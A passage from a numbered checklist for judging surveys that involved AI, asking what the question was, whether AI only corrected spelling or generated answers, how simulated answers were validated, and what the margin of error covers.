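4. What exactly did the question say, who was supposed to answer it, and when?
5. What did AI do? Using it to correct a questionnaire's spelling is very different from using it to generate the answers.
6. If a model generated the answers, how far off were its earlier estimates on similar questions, and who checked them against real people?
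7. What does the margin of error cover? If someone calculated it from the number of simulated respondents, ignore it.
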